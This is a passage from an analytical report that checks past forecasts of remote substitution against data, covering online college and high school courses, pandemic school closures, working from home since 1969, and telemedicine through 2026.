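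Horn's explanation is that federal relief money kept weak colleges open. This is plausible because closures rose again as the money ran out. Kelchen and colleagues count more than four dozen nonprofit closures between 2022 and 2024. A forecaster in 2020 could hardly have known how much Congress would spend, but a government rescue is an ordinary response to a crisis, and nobody who made the forecast said it assumed there would be no rescue.

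### What did move online

Campuses stayed open, but a large part of their teaching moved online. Federal enrolment surveys count the college students who take some or all of their courses at a distance, which now nearly always means online.

| Autumn | All courses online | Some courses online | None online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 13 per cent | 13 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 2019 | 17 per cent | 20 per cent | 63 per cent |
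| 2020 | 45 per cent | 28 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 2022 | 26 per cent | 28 per cent | 46 per cent |

The figures for autumn 2023 were almost the same as for 2022, so online study seems to have settled well above its level before the pandemic. Enthusiasts often quote the share of students who take at least one course online, which is more than half, as though it were the share of all study that is online. About 26 per cent of students take all of their courses online, and another 28 per cent take only some of them online. If the second group takes half of its courses online, online courses make up 26 + 14 = 40 per cent of study. That group would have to take more than 85 per cent of its courses online for the online share to pass half.

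Campuses have lost at most that 40 per cent to online study, because some online students would not have come to a campus at all. Total enrolment fell from about 20.6 million in 2012 to 18.6 million in 2022. Over the same years, the number of students taking at least some courses on campus fell from about 18 million to under 14 million, while the number studying entirely online grew by more than 2 million. If all the additional online students would otherwise have gone to a campus, online study explains about half of the fall in campus attendance, and lower enrolment explains the rest.

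Online courses have partly replaced classroom teaching, and this is the largest lasting shift away from the classroom in the record since the 1880s. It took a different form from what Drucker, Christensen and Thrun expected. Most of the students in the table take their online courses from a college that also has a campus, and many live near it. The colleges adopted the technology themselves, and students used it to avoid some trips to campus while keeping the same institution, fees and degree.

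### Half of all high school courses

In *Disrupting Class* (2008), Christensen, Horn and Curtis Johnson had already predicted that half of all American high school courses would be online by 2019. *In 15 Years Half Of U.S. Universities Will Be In Bankruptcy* (2013), a post on the teacher's blog The Fischbowl, gave the date of their forecast as "2018 or so".

The forecast that half of courses would be online by 2019 came from a substitution curve. When a new product replaces an old one, the ratio of new sales to old often grows by a steady percentage each year. Online courses were about 1 per cent of the total in 2007, a ratio of 1 to 99. To reach half, a ratio of 1 to 1, the ratio had to grow 99-fold in twelve years, or about 47 per cent a year. On that path the share would still be only about 9 per cent after six years and would then climb steeply, so the forecast could be on schedule for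 years while almost nothing seemed to change. The method assumes that the new product will go on to replace the old one, but growth may stop at the small group it suits, and a forecaster cannot tell from the early data whether it will.

The forecast missed by a wide margin. The United States has about 15 million public high school pupils, who each take roughly twelve half-year courses a year, for a total of about 180 million enrolments. Counts from the mid-2010s put online enrolments at a few million, and even ten million would have been less than 6 per cent of the total. Full-time virtual schools, which teach entirely online, had about 300,000 pupils in 2017–18, or 0.6 per cent of public school pupils. Online courses mostly served pupils who needed to repeat a class they had failed or whose school did not offer the subject.

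### Emergency remote teaching

In March 2020, within months of the forecast's due date, schools closed in nearly all states and almost every high school course in the United States moved online. Teachers began giving lessons by video call, often with a few days' notice. Some districts reopened that autumn, and others stayed remote for most of the school year.

The pandemic school closures were a harsh test of whether children could learn without a school. In the Netherlands, where schools closed for only eight weeks and most homes had fast internet, Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen compared about 350,000 primary pupils' test results from just before and just after the closure. Pupils made little or no progress while learning from home, and the losses were up to 60 per cent larger among children whose parents had little education.

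American results varied with how long schools stayed remote. Dan Goldhaber, Thomas Kane and colleagues analysed the mathematics and reading scores of 2.1 million pupils in *The Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction During the Pandemic* (2022). According to Kane, pupils who attended in person for nearly all of 2020–21 fell behind by about 20 per cent of a normal year's learning in mathematics, and those who stayed home for most of it fell behind by about 50 per cent. The gap between rich and poor schools widened most where teaching was remote. Districts did not choose to stay remote at random, so some of the difference may come from local infections or hardship, but the difference also appeared among schools with similar levels of poverty. The 20 per cent loss in open schools shows how much harm the pandemic did by itself.

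Mathematics scores among thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds fell 8 points on the 2022 national tests, the largest drop since the tests began in 1990. By 2024 that age group had recovered none of the loss, and reading scores had fallen further.

Emergency teaching is a poor guide to carefully planned online schooling, but planned online schools had also done badly. In 2015 researchers at Stanford's CREDO centre compared pupils in full-time online charter schools, which are publicly funded and independently run, with similar pupils in ordinary public schools. The online pupils learned less in a year, and the researchers equated the gap to 180 days of schooling in mathematics, which is a whole school year, and 72 days in reading.

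Closing the buildings also took away the childcare, meals and company that schools provide. Parents of young children had to supervise lessons themselves or stop work. When the buildings reopened, nearly all families sent their children back, even in districts that offered to continue online. By the autumn of 2021 almost every American public school was teaching in person full time. Virtual schools kept some of their new pupils and roughly doubled in size. They now teach between 1 and 3 per cent of American children, depending on whether the count uses school rolls or parent surveys.

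## Working from home, 1969 to 2026

Nearly all American children went back to their classrooms when schools reopened, but many of their parents kept working from home for all or part of the week. People had been forecasting that shift for half a century, though it had barely begun before 2020.

### Forecasts from 1969 to 1995

Alan Kiron, a scientist at the US Patent Office, wrote in the Washington Post in 1969 that computers and new communication tools could change where people lived and worked. According to Route Fifty's *50 years of bold predictions about remote work*, he called the idea "dominetics", a name that never caught on. In *Commuters -- Stay Home!*, Young (1971), a NASA official, made a fuller case. Young used National Academy of Engineering estimates that 65 per cent of professional and technical staff, 75 per cent of clerical workers and 20 per cent of managers could work remotely.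 With a few salespeople added, that came to 16.6 million people, half of the country's white-collar workers. Young did not forecast how many would do so.

According to later academic writing on telework, the telephone company AT&T expected in 1971 that all Americans would be working from home by 1990. This account is second-hand, so AT&T's exact wording is uncertain. Taken literally, the forecast is odd, since AT&T's own line repairers could not work from home. The engineers' estimate covered only about a fifth of American workers.

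In *The Third Wave* (1980), the futurist Alvin Toffler gave the idea its best-known name, the "electronic cottage". He collected managers' guesses about how much of their work could be done outside the workplace. The guesses at one Hewlett-Packard factory implied 35 to 50 per cent of the workforce, and a vice-president at a Canadian drug company said 75 per cent. He expected the shift to be slow and perhaps painful, and he warned readers not to underestimate the need for face-to-face contact.

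Jack Nilles, the University of Southern California researcher who coined the word "telecommuting", estimated in a 1981 article reprinted in Interesting Ideas' *Work From Home* that up to 10 million people might be telecommuting by 1990 if trends stayed favourable. Peter Drucker, who later expected university campuses to become relics, declared in 1993 that commuting to the office was obsolete because the tools now existed to "move information, and with it office work, to where the people are".

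| Forecaster | Claim | Due date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiron, 1969 | New tools could change where people work | None | No score, because it says only "could" |
| AT&T, 1971 (second-hand) | All Americans work from home | 1990 | Miss |
| Toffler, 1980 | The home becomes a central place of work | None | No score, because it gives no share or date |
| Nilles, 1981 | Up to 10 million telecommuters | 1990 | Not a displacement forecast |
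| Drucker, 1993 | Commuting to the office is obsolete | None | Undated, and untrue in December 2026 |

Nilles forecast ten million American telecommuters by 1990, which would have been about 8 per cent of workers that year. Offices would have survived even if he had been right. The 1990 census found about 3.4 million people who usually worked at home, including farmers and the self-employed.

The astronomer Clifford Stoll doubted in 1995 that working from home would replace offices, though he said it might suit data entry or telephone sales, where people never had to meet. The passage is in Elon University's collection of early internet predictions.

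### The insurance company

Nilles's forecast grew out of a study he began in 1973, shortly before an oil embargo made petrol scarce. His team examined a Los Angeles insurance company with 2,048 employees. According to Toffler, the employees travelled an average of 21.4 miles a day, or 12.4 million miles a year in total. At 22 cents a mile, this cost $2.73 million a year. Few homes had any office equipment beyond a telephone, so Nilles proposed splitting the company into smaller offices near where the staff lived.

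Toffler thought the company could have used the savings to hire nearly 300 more people at $10,000 each. But employees paid for most of that travel. A better guide to the company's saving is the $520 a year it paid each downtown worker above the going rate in outlying districts. If all 2,048 received it, the total was about $1.06 million, enough to hire 106 people. The company would also have saved on parking and rent.

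The company also tried the idea. In *Commentary*, a chapter from the mid-1980s, Nilles reported that clerical workers and underwriters in a remote office became 15 per cent more productive and that annual staff turnover fell from 33 per cent to zero. He acknowledged that employees in such trials may work harder because managers are paying attention to them. Even so, the figures made a reasonable business case for remote work before anyone could buy a personal computer.

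By the mid-1980s Nilles could count little more than two dozen organisations that had tried telecommuting. He told *Government Executive*, in *The Invention of Telecommuting*, that "technology was not the limiting factor" and that changes in organisation and management mattered far more. Young had similarly blamed "cultural inertia" in 1971. To overcome it, he wanted the government to make employers pay staff for their travelling time, so that the cost of commuting would fall on those who could reduce it.

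Nilles advocated telecommuting, and his conclusion probably understates how much equipment mattered. A typist in 1975 could work at home with a telephone and a typewriter, but a team could not argue over a shared document that way.

### Why it stayed rare

In the 1990s Patricia Mokhtarian and Ilan Salomon surveyed 628 employees of the City of San Diego. Nearly nine in ten wanted to telecommute, but little more than one in ten did. Most of those who wanted to thought their jobs were unsuitable, had managers who would not agree, or did not know it was possible. The researchers called telecommuting a "preferred impossible alternative".

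Even people who could work from home rarely did so every day. Mokhtarian estimated in 1998 that about 6.1 per cent of the American workforce telecommuted, for 1.2 days a week on average. That put about 1.5 per cent of workers at home on a typical working day. About half of those who started telecommuting gave it up within a year or so. Some missed their colleagues, some lacked the discipline or found home distracting, and some liked the commute as a break between work and family. When Continental Bank in Chicago sent two typists home with word processors in 1978, one was content, but the other became lonely and was pleased to return to the office.

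The share of Americans who worked mostly at home rose from a little over 2 per cent in 1980 to 3.2 per cent in 2000 and about 4.5 per cent in the mid-2010s. Over the same years, computers and telephone calls became vastly cheaper. Toffler had predicted that work would start to move home once communication cost less than commuting. For many office jobs, communication must have become the cheaper of the two long before 2019, yet most of the work stayed in the office.

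A lack of proof that home working could be profitable doesn't explain this either. In 2010 the Chinese travel agency Ctrip ran a randomised trial in its Shanghai call centre. The researchers were the firm's co-founder, James Liang, and the economists Nicholas Bloom, John Roberts and Zhichun Jenny Ying. About half of the staff in two departments volunteered, and 249 of them qualified by having at least six months' service, a broadband connection and a room of their own. The 131 with even-numbered birthdays worked at home four days in five for nine months, while the other 118 stayed in the office.

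Performance among Ctrip's home workers rose by 13 per cent. About 9 points of the gain came from working more minutes per shift, with shorter breaks and fewer sick days, and 4 points from handling more calls per minute. Resignations halved, and the company estimated that it saved about $2,000 a year per home worker. But home workers were less likely to be promoted than equally good performers in the office, and many felt isolated. When Ctrip then let everyone choose where to work, over half of the trial's participants switched location. The gain rose to 22 per cent, because those who worked badly at home had returned to the office.

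The trial involved call-centre workers, whose output a computer could count. Stoll had thought this kind of job might suit working from home. The trial was widely reported, but most employers carried on as before.

### The jump and the plateau

Americans worked about 5 to 7 per cent of paid days at home in 2019. The share reached roughly 60 per cent in the spring of 2020, fell quickly, and then settled well above its 2019 level. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023), in *The Evolution of Work from Home*, put it at 28 per cent in June 2023. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, give the latest figure, about 26 per cent in July 2026. They calculate that the pandemic increased home working by as much as almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic pace.

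Between September 2025 and August 2026, 12 per cent of full-time employees worked entirely at home, 26 per cent split the week and 62 per cent were on site every day. Nilles expected fewer than one in ten telecommuters to be at home full time, but about one in three now are (12 of every 38).

The researchers describe home working as having stabilised since about 2023, but their own figures show a slow decline, particularly among graduates.

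| Education | 2020 | 2023 | 2026, to August |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 31.4 per cent | 20.1 per cent | 19.1 per cent |
| One to three years of college | 39.0 per cent | 25.9 per cent | 23.1 per cent |
| Four-year degree | 54.5 per cent | 34.8 per cent | 30.8 per cent |
| Graduate degree | 59.0 per cent | 36.0 per cent | 32.7 per cent |

The monthly series is too noisy to show whether the decline is continuing. In FRED's copy of the same survey, *Work from Home Rate* (2026), the share fell from 27.3 per cent in December 2025 to 24.5 per cent in January, but had risen to 26.9 per cent by March.

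Nearly every full day worked at home replaces a day at a workplace, whereas a remote consultation with a doctor may be in addition to in-person visits. The share of days worked at home is therefore close to the share of workplace attendance lost, and the outcome is partial substitution. Of the shifts away from in-person institutions covered so far, this is the largest that took place within a single year and lasted.

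### How the survey counts

The 26 per cent figure comes from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly online survey that began in May 2020. It covers Americans aged 20 to 64 who earned at least $10,000 in the previous year. Respondents report, for each day of the previous week, whether they worked a full day (six hours or more) and where. The figure is the number of full days worked at home divided by all full days worked.

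In *Measuring Work from Home*, Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025) discard survey respondents who finish too fast, about 15 per cent of the total, and then those who fail simple checks. One check asks the colour of grass and instructs respondents to answer purple. They weight the remaining responses to match the workforce by age, sex, education and earnings.

Other surveys from 2023 gave very different results.

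| Survey | What it counts | Result, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Household Pulse Survey | Days at home, from a question about the whole household | 29.1 per cent |
| Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes | Full days at home | 28.7 per cent |
| American Time Use Survey | Full days at home, from a diary of one day | 19.8 per cent |
| Current Population Survey | Paid hours worked at home | 14.3 per cent |
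| American Community Survey | People whose usual way of getting to work is not to travel | 13.9 per cent |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from how the survey questions are worded. The American Community Survey asks how someone usually travels to work and tells them to choose the method that covers most of the distance. A person who drives in on Mondays and stays at home the other four days should answer "driving", so the survey counts only fully remote workers as working from home. The Current Population Survey mentioned the pandemic before its question and asked about work at home "for pay". When Buckman and colleagues tested a version without those features on some of their own respondents, the reported share of hours worked at home rose by 3 percentage points.

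In *How Many People Work From Home?* (2026), the economics writer Decker argues that the online survey's figure is too high because people who answer online surveys are also more likely to work online. He notes that the survey shows about 20 per cent of days in hotels and restaurants being worked at home, which is hard to believe of cooks and cleaners. He also points to estimates that only about 37 per cent of jobs can be done at home. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* gives nearly the same share for 2024–25. If Americans work 26 per cent of days at home, they are using about 70 per cent of that capacity. Decker prefers the diary figure of around 20 per cent.

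The two surveys disagree less than they appear to. The diary figure leaves out the self-employed, who work at home more than twice as often as employees, and Buckman and colleagues find that dropping them from the online survey closes almost half of the gap. They acknowledge that their sample may still contain too many people who are comfortable online. The diary survey also has a weakness, since only 36 per cent of the people approached in 2022 took part. The true share is probably between 20 and 26 per cent. The usual claim that home working has risen fourfold since 2019 is too high, because it compares a diary figure for 2019 with an online figure for later years. Diaries alone suggest that it has roughly tripled.

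Office entry records suggest a bigger change. In December 2024 Kastle, a security company that tracks entries to 2,600 American buildings, recorded attendance 45 per cent below its level of early February 2020, which means more than half of in-person work there had continued. Most of the buildings are offices, so the figure leaves out shops, factories and hospitals, where few people can work from home.

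Attendance may overstate how much of the office's old function remains. In *Remote Work from the Office*, Emanuel and Harrington (2026) surveyed college-educated Americans and found that they spend roughly half of their office days entirely on video calls or working alone. People also worked alone at their desks in 2019, but they don't need an office to call a colleague in another building.

### Why the forced switch lasted

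The benefit of working at home depends partly on whether colleagues do it too. In a hypothetical team of ten, each person would save $20 in travel and time by spending a day at home. Someone who stayed home while the other nine met in a room would miss conversations worth $30, but if all ten were on video, each would lose only $10. Anyone who stayed home alone would be $10 worse off, while each person would be $10 better off if everyone stayed home. Cheaper computers would hardly change these amounts, so a whole team could remain in the office for decades even as costs fell. An order sending everyone home at once would remove the loss that comes from being the first to switch.

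Managers who let staff work from home took a risk, and few wanted to try it alone. In 2020 the pandemic sent staff home without managers having to approve it. Barrero, Bloom and Davis gave other reasons in 2021 to expect the change to last: home working had gone better than people expected, workers and firms had already paid for equipment and learned to use it, and the stigma had faded.

Comparisons between countries support this account. Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2022) surveyed full-time workers in 27 countries and found that employers planned more home working after the pandemic where lockdowns had been stricter. Employers also planned more of it for workers who found themselves more productive at home than they had expected. Countries with strict lockdowns differ in other ways too, so the lockdown finding is only suggestive.

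Computing's *Fifty years of telecommuting*, an interview with Nilles, reports that people took up telecommuting during the 1973 oil crisis and after the 1989 earthquake in California, mostly temporarily. Those shocks were shorter or more local than the 2020 pandemic, and the tools were poor. In a pandemic in 1985, office workers would have had to work from home by telephone and post. The video calls, shared files and fast home connections of 2020 were necessary, which qualifies Nilles's view that technology was never the obstacle. But they had existed for years without emptying offices.

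Schools also had to go remote in 2020 but returned to normal, and doctors' video visits, which surged that year too, fell back much further than home working did. Unlike schoolchildren, most office workers need no supervision at home, and they badly wanted to keep the arrangement. On average, Americans in the survey valued the option to work at home two or three days a week at about 8 per cent of their pay.

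The pattern of office days also fits the idea that workers go in when their colleagues do. Over half of cardholders come in on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays, compared with 42 per cent on Mondays and 32 per cent on Fridays, according to data from Kastle's card readers. Workplace habits matter too, and younger firms had fewer to unlearn. *Younger Firms and CEOs Allow More Work from Home* (Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that people at firms founded after 2015 work at home almost twice as often as people at firms founded before 1990.

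### The second trial

In August 2021 Bloom, Liang and Ruobing Han began a six-month trial at Trip.com, as Ctrip was by then called. It covered 1,612 graduates in engineering, marketing and finance, whose work is harder to measure than a call-taker's. Employees with odd-numbered birthdays could work at home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest came in all five days.

Resignations fell by a third, from 7.2 to 4.8 per cent. There was no significant difference in performance reviews over the next two years, in promotions, or in the amount of code engineers wrote. Before the trial, the 395 managers taking part expected home working to cut productivity by 2.6 per cent on average. Afterwards they thought it had raised productivity by 1 per cent. The company extended the arrangement to all its staff.

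Full-time home working has had more mixed results. In a trial in India, data-entry workers randomly assigned to work at home were 18 per cent less productive than those in an office, partly because the office workers learned faster. This conflicts with the Ctrip result for another routine job and with Stoll's guess that data entry would be an easy case. Many employers have since chosen an arrangement similar to Trip.com's two days a week at home.

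### Forecasts since 2020

In April 2020 Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian software company with about 450,000 staff, announced that by 2025 only a quarter of them would need to be in its offices at any one time. In the autumn of 2023 it told employees to work in the office five days a week. This failed forecast was unusual because the company could have made it come true.

Tobi Lütke, who runs the Canadian software company Shopify, announced in May 2020 that most of his staff would permanently work remotely and that "office centricity is over". Shopify stayed remote, but the claim was wrong about companies in general. Six years later, 62 per cent of American full-time employees were on site every day. Mark Zuckerberg said in the same month that about half of Facebook's employees could be working remotely within five to ten years. This report does not score that forecast because he said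 only that it could happen, but by the autumn of 2023 his company required most of its office staff to attend three days a week.

Forecasts of a full return to the office have done no better. The accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 1,300 chief executives of large companies in 2023, and 64 per cent expected office staff to be back full time within three years. When that period ended in the autumn of 2026, about half of full-time US employees with a degree were still working at home at least one day a week. That figure includes smaller firms, which KPMG did not survey, but the forecast was almost certainly wrong for the United States. In KPMG's 2024 survey, the share expecting a full return within three years, this time by 2027, rose to 83 per cent.

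Many firms have also only loosely enforced their orders to return to the office. *Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View of Work* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) found that 70 per cent of American firms do not check whether employees meet their requirements for on-site work.

The most accurate forecast came from asking people what their own employers planned. In 2021 Barrero, Bloom and Davis used such answers to predict that Americans would work about 20 per cent of full days at home after the pandemic. That was almost exactly right according to the diary survey and somewhat too low according to their own. A forecast American executives made in 2023 looks less secure. According to Barrero and colleagues, the executives expected modest increases in fully remote and hybrid jobs at their own companies by 2028, but the share of days worked at home has so far edged down.

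## Seeing a doctor at a distance, 1924 to 2026

In the spring of 2020 American doctors switched to video and telephone appointments almost as abruptly as office workers began working from home. Much office work stayed remote, but most patients went back to seeing their doctors in person. The idea of remote medicine dates back to at least 1879, when, according to Passey's *From science fiction to telemedicine* (2024), a letter in The Lancet, a British medical journal, suggested that doctors use the telephone to avoid unnecessary visits.

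### Gernsback's mechanical hands

The most famous early picture of a video visit, the April 1924 cover of *Radio News*, was a joke. It showed a boy sitting on his bed and sticking out his tongue at a screen, with the title "The Radio Doctor—Maybe!" The story inside, credited to "Fips, Head Office Boy", is a spoof, and the magazine intended it for April Fool's Day, according to Radio World's *April Highlights of Radio Tech History* (2024). Fips demonstrates the machine on his editor. The distant doctor finds the editor's heart sluggish and suspects heartlessness, and then a short circuit burns the editor's hand. Kao (2001), in *Back to the Future*, reads the cover as a prediction of telemedicine, but the story can't be scored as a forecast because it doesn't give a date or the share of visits that would happen remotely.

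The real editor was Hugo Gernsback, a radio pioneer who published several magazines and had sold radio parts by mail. In February 1925 he made the forecast seriously, describing the "teledactyl", a pair of mechanical arms in the patient's room that would copy the movements of a doctor sitting at controls miles away and watching on a screen. When the arms met resistance, the doctor's controls would resist equally. Gernsback wrote that the busy doctor "fifty years hence", in 1975, would not be able to visit patients as he did then. Smithsonian magazine's *Telemedicine Predicted in 1925* (2012) reprints long extracts.

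Thirty years later, Gernsback (1955) returned to the idea in *Teledoctor*, imagining a patient with a fever who rents a television set with mechanical hands from the local druggist for $3.50 a day. The patient would plug it into a special telephone jack and dial the doctor, who would move the set into position by remote control. A microphone on the back of the right hand would pick up the heartbeat, and the hands could write a prescription, change a bandage or press a spring-loaded injection against the arm. Apart from serious operations, the doctor could do "almost anything by teledoctoring that he can do in person", and could treat ten times as many patients.

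Gernsback said this would happen "soon" and in "the near future". Allowing a generous twenty years for "soon", his forecast was also due in 1975. Both forecasts were wrong, as hardly any patients had seen a doctor on a screen by then. Doctors did stop visiting patients at home, as he expected. House calls fell from about four in ten meetings between American doctors and patients in 1930 to fewer than one in a hundred by 1980. But patients travelled to the doctor instead, so telemedicine did not cause the change.

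He did recognize the main difficulty, that a doctor often has to touch the patient. Most of the remote medicine that followed used cameras, which let doctors see patients but not touch them.

### Television links that lived on grants

In 1959 psychiatrists in Nebraska began consulting between two sites by closed-circuit television. Around 1970 doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston were using a similar link to treat employees at Logan Airport. NASA had been developing remote care for astronauts and was ready to try it on Earth by 1971. Its STARPAHC project used two-way television, radio and instruments that transmitted readings to connect the Tohono O'odham people, then known as the Papago, with nurses and doctors hundreds of miles away.

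Passey notes that early networks were expensive to develop and maintain, which limited their spread. Grants paid for much of the work, and most projects closed when the grants ended. Of the North American programmes that began before 1986, only one, at Memorial University of Newfoundland, was still running in the mid-1990s. A television consultation needed costly equipment, a doctor at one end and often a nurse with the patient at the other. School television had the same problem of paying for both equipment and staff.

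According to Smithsonian magazine, equipment became cheaper in the 1980s, and the telephone companies AT&T and Pacific Bell revived the idea of remote doctor visits in concept videos in the 1990s. Such videos do not specify what share of care would be remote or by when, so they cannot be scored as forecasts. Remote care stayed rare into the early 2000s.

Some later figures made remote care look common. In 2016 Bernard Tyson, who ran the American health group Kaiser Permanente, said that 52 per cent of its contacts with patients in the previous year had been remote. The total included secure emails, some of which must have saved a trip, but a short message counted the same as a half-hour appointment.

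### What stood in the way before 2020

An American doctor generally needs a licence from the state where the patient is, so a psychiatrist in New York whose patient moved to New Jersey would need a second licence to continue by video.

Payment was a bigger obstacle. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Before March 2020 it paid for remote care only for established patients in rural areas or places short of health workers, and only from certain kinds of provider, according to the *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Medicare also generally required the patient to be at a clinic or hospital during the call, so patients still had to travel for a remote visit. Many private insurers paid less for remote visits than for in-person ones, or nothing at all.

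*Video visits go viral*, a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte, cites an April 2020 survey in which 66 per cent of respondents thought a doctor or nurse had to physically examine them to understand their needs.

Equipment was less of a problem. *Patient-Facing Telehealth*, Kane's study for the American Medical Association, found that in 2018 a quarter of doctors already worked in practices that used some form of telehealth. Yet less than 1 per cent of visits in 2019 were remote.

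In March 2020 the federal government lifted Medicare's main restrictions on telehealth, and most states relaxed their licensing rules. Doctors still could not touch remote patients, so the following years were a test of how much of the delay in adopting telehealth had been due to the rules.

### The forecasts of 2020

Telehealth (visits by video or telephone) made up more than 40 per cent of Medicare outpatient visits in the first months of the pandemic, according to Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown*. The share was high partly because many people had cancelled ordinary appointments. For example, if a clinic went from 1,000 visits a month to 400 in person and 280 remote, its remote share would be 41 per cent, but remote visits would have replaced only 28 per cent of its normal work. *Telehealth Utilization During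 the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review of studies from that year, describes two in which remote visits made up for only part of the fall in ordinary appointments. About a third of provider organisations never used telehealth in 2020.

The market research firm Forrester made the boldest forecast. In early April its analysts Jeff Becker and Arielle Trzcinski predicted in *US Virtual Care Visits To Soar To More Than 1 Billion* (2020) that the United States would have more than a billion virtual visits that year, 900 million of them related to Covid-19. Becker's Hospital Review's *Led by COVID-19 surge, virtual visits will surpass 1B in 2020* (2020) reported that the forecast also included 200 million visits for general care and flu and 80 million for mental health. Thompson's *Will the telemedicine boom outlast the pandemic?* (2020) reported in late July that experts still thought the country was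 on track for a billion.

Forrester's forecast was far too high. The United States recorded about 20 million Covid-19 cases in 2020, so the 900 million Covid-19 visits it predicted would have meant 45 for each case. Americans normally make roughly a billion visits to doctors' offices in a year, and the remote share peaked at about a third in April. Even if that share had lasted all year, there would have been little more than 300 million remote visits. Most of the visits Forrester expected were new care for a new disease, so it was not forecasting that remote visits would replace in-person ones.

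The consultancy McKinsey estimated in May 2020 that up to $250 billion a year of American health spending could move to virtual care. Because the estimate covered only what could happen, it can't be scored. But McKinsey's *Telehealth* (2021), published that July, reported that the remote share of office and outpatient visits had largely stabilised at 13 to 17 per cent, more than two-thirds of what the firm had thought possible. That conclusion was premature at best. Another set of records, described in The Hospitalist, had put the share at only 6 per cent in October 2020 and 8 per cent that December, and nearly every later measure is closer to those figures than to McKinsey's.

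Deloitte made a much smaller forecast, that video would rise from about 1 per cent of doctors' visits worldwide in 2019 to 5 per cent in 2021. No worldwide count is precise enough to check it, but 5 per cent is close to where American telehealth settled. Deloitte also thought that video might never completely replace in-person consultations.

Ateev Mehrotra, then a health policy researcher at Harvard, told an interviewer that July, "The genie's out of the bottle. We can't go back." The forecast was correct in that doctors kept using telehealth. Mehrotra is the first author of the 2025 brief that put the Medicare share at about 5 per cent.

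### Where the share settled

The remote share of Medicare outpatient visits has fallen to about an eighth of its 2020 peak, while home working remains at more than two-fifths of its own peak. Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues (2026) examined 411 million primary care visits between July 2022 and October 2025 in *Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits Has Stabilized*. The remote share fell from just over 8 per cent to just under 6 per cent, and has been around 6 to 7 per cent since 2023.

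Other measures make telehealth look much more common, because they count people or practices that use it at all.

| Source | What it counts | 2020 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Medicare outpatient visits held remotely | Over 40 per cent, first months | About 5 per cent, 2025 |
| CMS | Medicare patients with at least one remote service in the year, among those who used an eligible service | 48 per cent | 23 per cent, 2025 |
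| Kane | Doctors who held a video visit in the previous week | 59.1 per cent | 49.6 per cent, 2024 |
| Kane | Doctors in practices that use telehealth | 79.0 per cent | 71.4 per cent, 2024 |

Remote care has also reached different patients from those its pioneers had in mind. Gernsback worried about patients in isolated regions, and Medicare's old rules favoured rural areas, but Bartelt and colleagues found that patients in metropolitan areas used telehealth about twice as often as those in rural areas and small towns. Adults aged 25 to 39 had more than 10 per cent of their primary-care visits remotely, compared with less than 2 per cent for children under three.

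### Did the payment rules hold it back?

The share of visits held remotely fell sharply even though Medicare kept paying for telehealth visits with patients at home for more than five years after March 2020. Payment rules can explain why telehealth was so rare before the pandemic, but not most of the later decline.

Mehrotra and colleagues point to uncertainty over payment. Congress never made the wider cover permanent for most kinds of care. In December 2022 it extended the cover to the end of 2024, and later extensions ran to March 2025 and then 30 September 2025. Clinics had to plan staffing and equipment knowing that payment might stop. This probably discouraged some, but seven in ten doctors worked in practices that used telehealth in 2024, so most had the means to hold more remote visits than they did.

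Medicare's temporary cover for remote visits lapsed on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown. In the first 17 days of October the remote share of office visits fell by 24 per cent among patients in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for each service, and by 13 per cent among patients in Medicare Advantage, whose private plans could keep paying. Payment clearly matters, but most remote visits continued while doctors did not know whether they would be paid. In November Congress authorised payment for the visits held during the gap and extended the cover to 30 January 2026 (Gavin 2026, *With telehealth coverage on the brink*). It has since extended the cover to the end of 2027. Cover for mental health treatment, stroke and substance use was already permanent.

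When Kane asked doctors why their practices held no video or telephone visits, 61 per cent said such visits were irrelevant to their specialties. Among the rest, 60 per cent said the doctors preferred to treat patients in person, and only 25 per cent cited low payment.

### Talk and touch

The share of visits held remotely differed greatly between specialties. In *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase* (Health Affairs Scholar, 2025), Lee, Chun and colleagues sorted specialties by how readily they had adopted telehealth. Remote visits made up the following shares among Medicare patients aged 65 and over from January 2021 to June 2024.

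| Group | Specialties | Remote share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Eye, ear, bone, hand, foot and plastic surgery, and similar | 5.3 per cent |
| Medium | Primary care and many medical specialties | 9.1 per cent |
| High | Psychiatry and psychology | 43.8 per cent |

Other records show the same order. Kane found that telehealth made up 31.2 per cent of psychiatrists' eligible Medicare spending, compared with an average of 3.7 per cent for all doctors. In *Resource Use Patterns in US Telehealth Services*, which covers visits from 2018 to 2023, telehealth made up 36.9 per cent of visits in psychiatry, 23.9 per cent in other behavioural health, 21.2 per cent in obesity medicine and 16.8 per cent in sleep medicine. These shares understate recent practice because the period includes two years before the pandemic.

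Claims from private insurers also show that much remote care consists of talking. According to FAIR Health's *Quarterly Telehealth Regional Tracker, January–March 2026* (2026), telehealth accounted for 5.51 per cent of medical claim lines in that quarter. Among patients with a telehealth claim, 35.0 per cent had psychotherapy and 52.1 per cent had a mental health diagnosis. Acute respiratory illnesses, such as coughs and colds, were the second most common diagnosis, at 4.9 per cent. The last three figures cover only telehealth patients, so they do not measure what proportion of all psychotherapy is remote.

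Video also works well outside psychiatry. Kane found that 84 per cent of endocrinologists, who treat diabetes and other hormone disorders, had held a video visit in the previous week, a slightly smaller share than among psychiatrists. Much of their work is discussing blood test results and adjusting doses. Obesity and sleep clinics also rely heavily on conversation and on readings that patients can collect at home. A visit can move online when the doctor can make a decision from conversation, a picture and readings from home.

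An ordinary appointment with a family doctor often combines conversation with something hands-on, such as a vaccination. Even one hands-on task requires the patient to come in, and the conversation may as well happen then. A technology that can handle most parts of a medical visit may therefore still replace very few whole visits.

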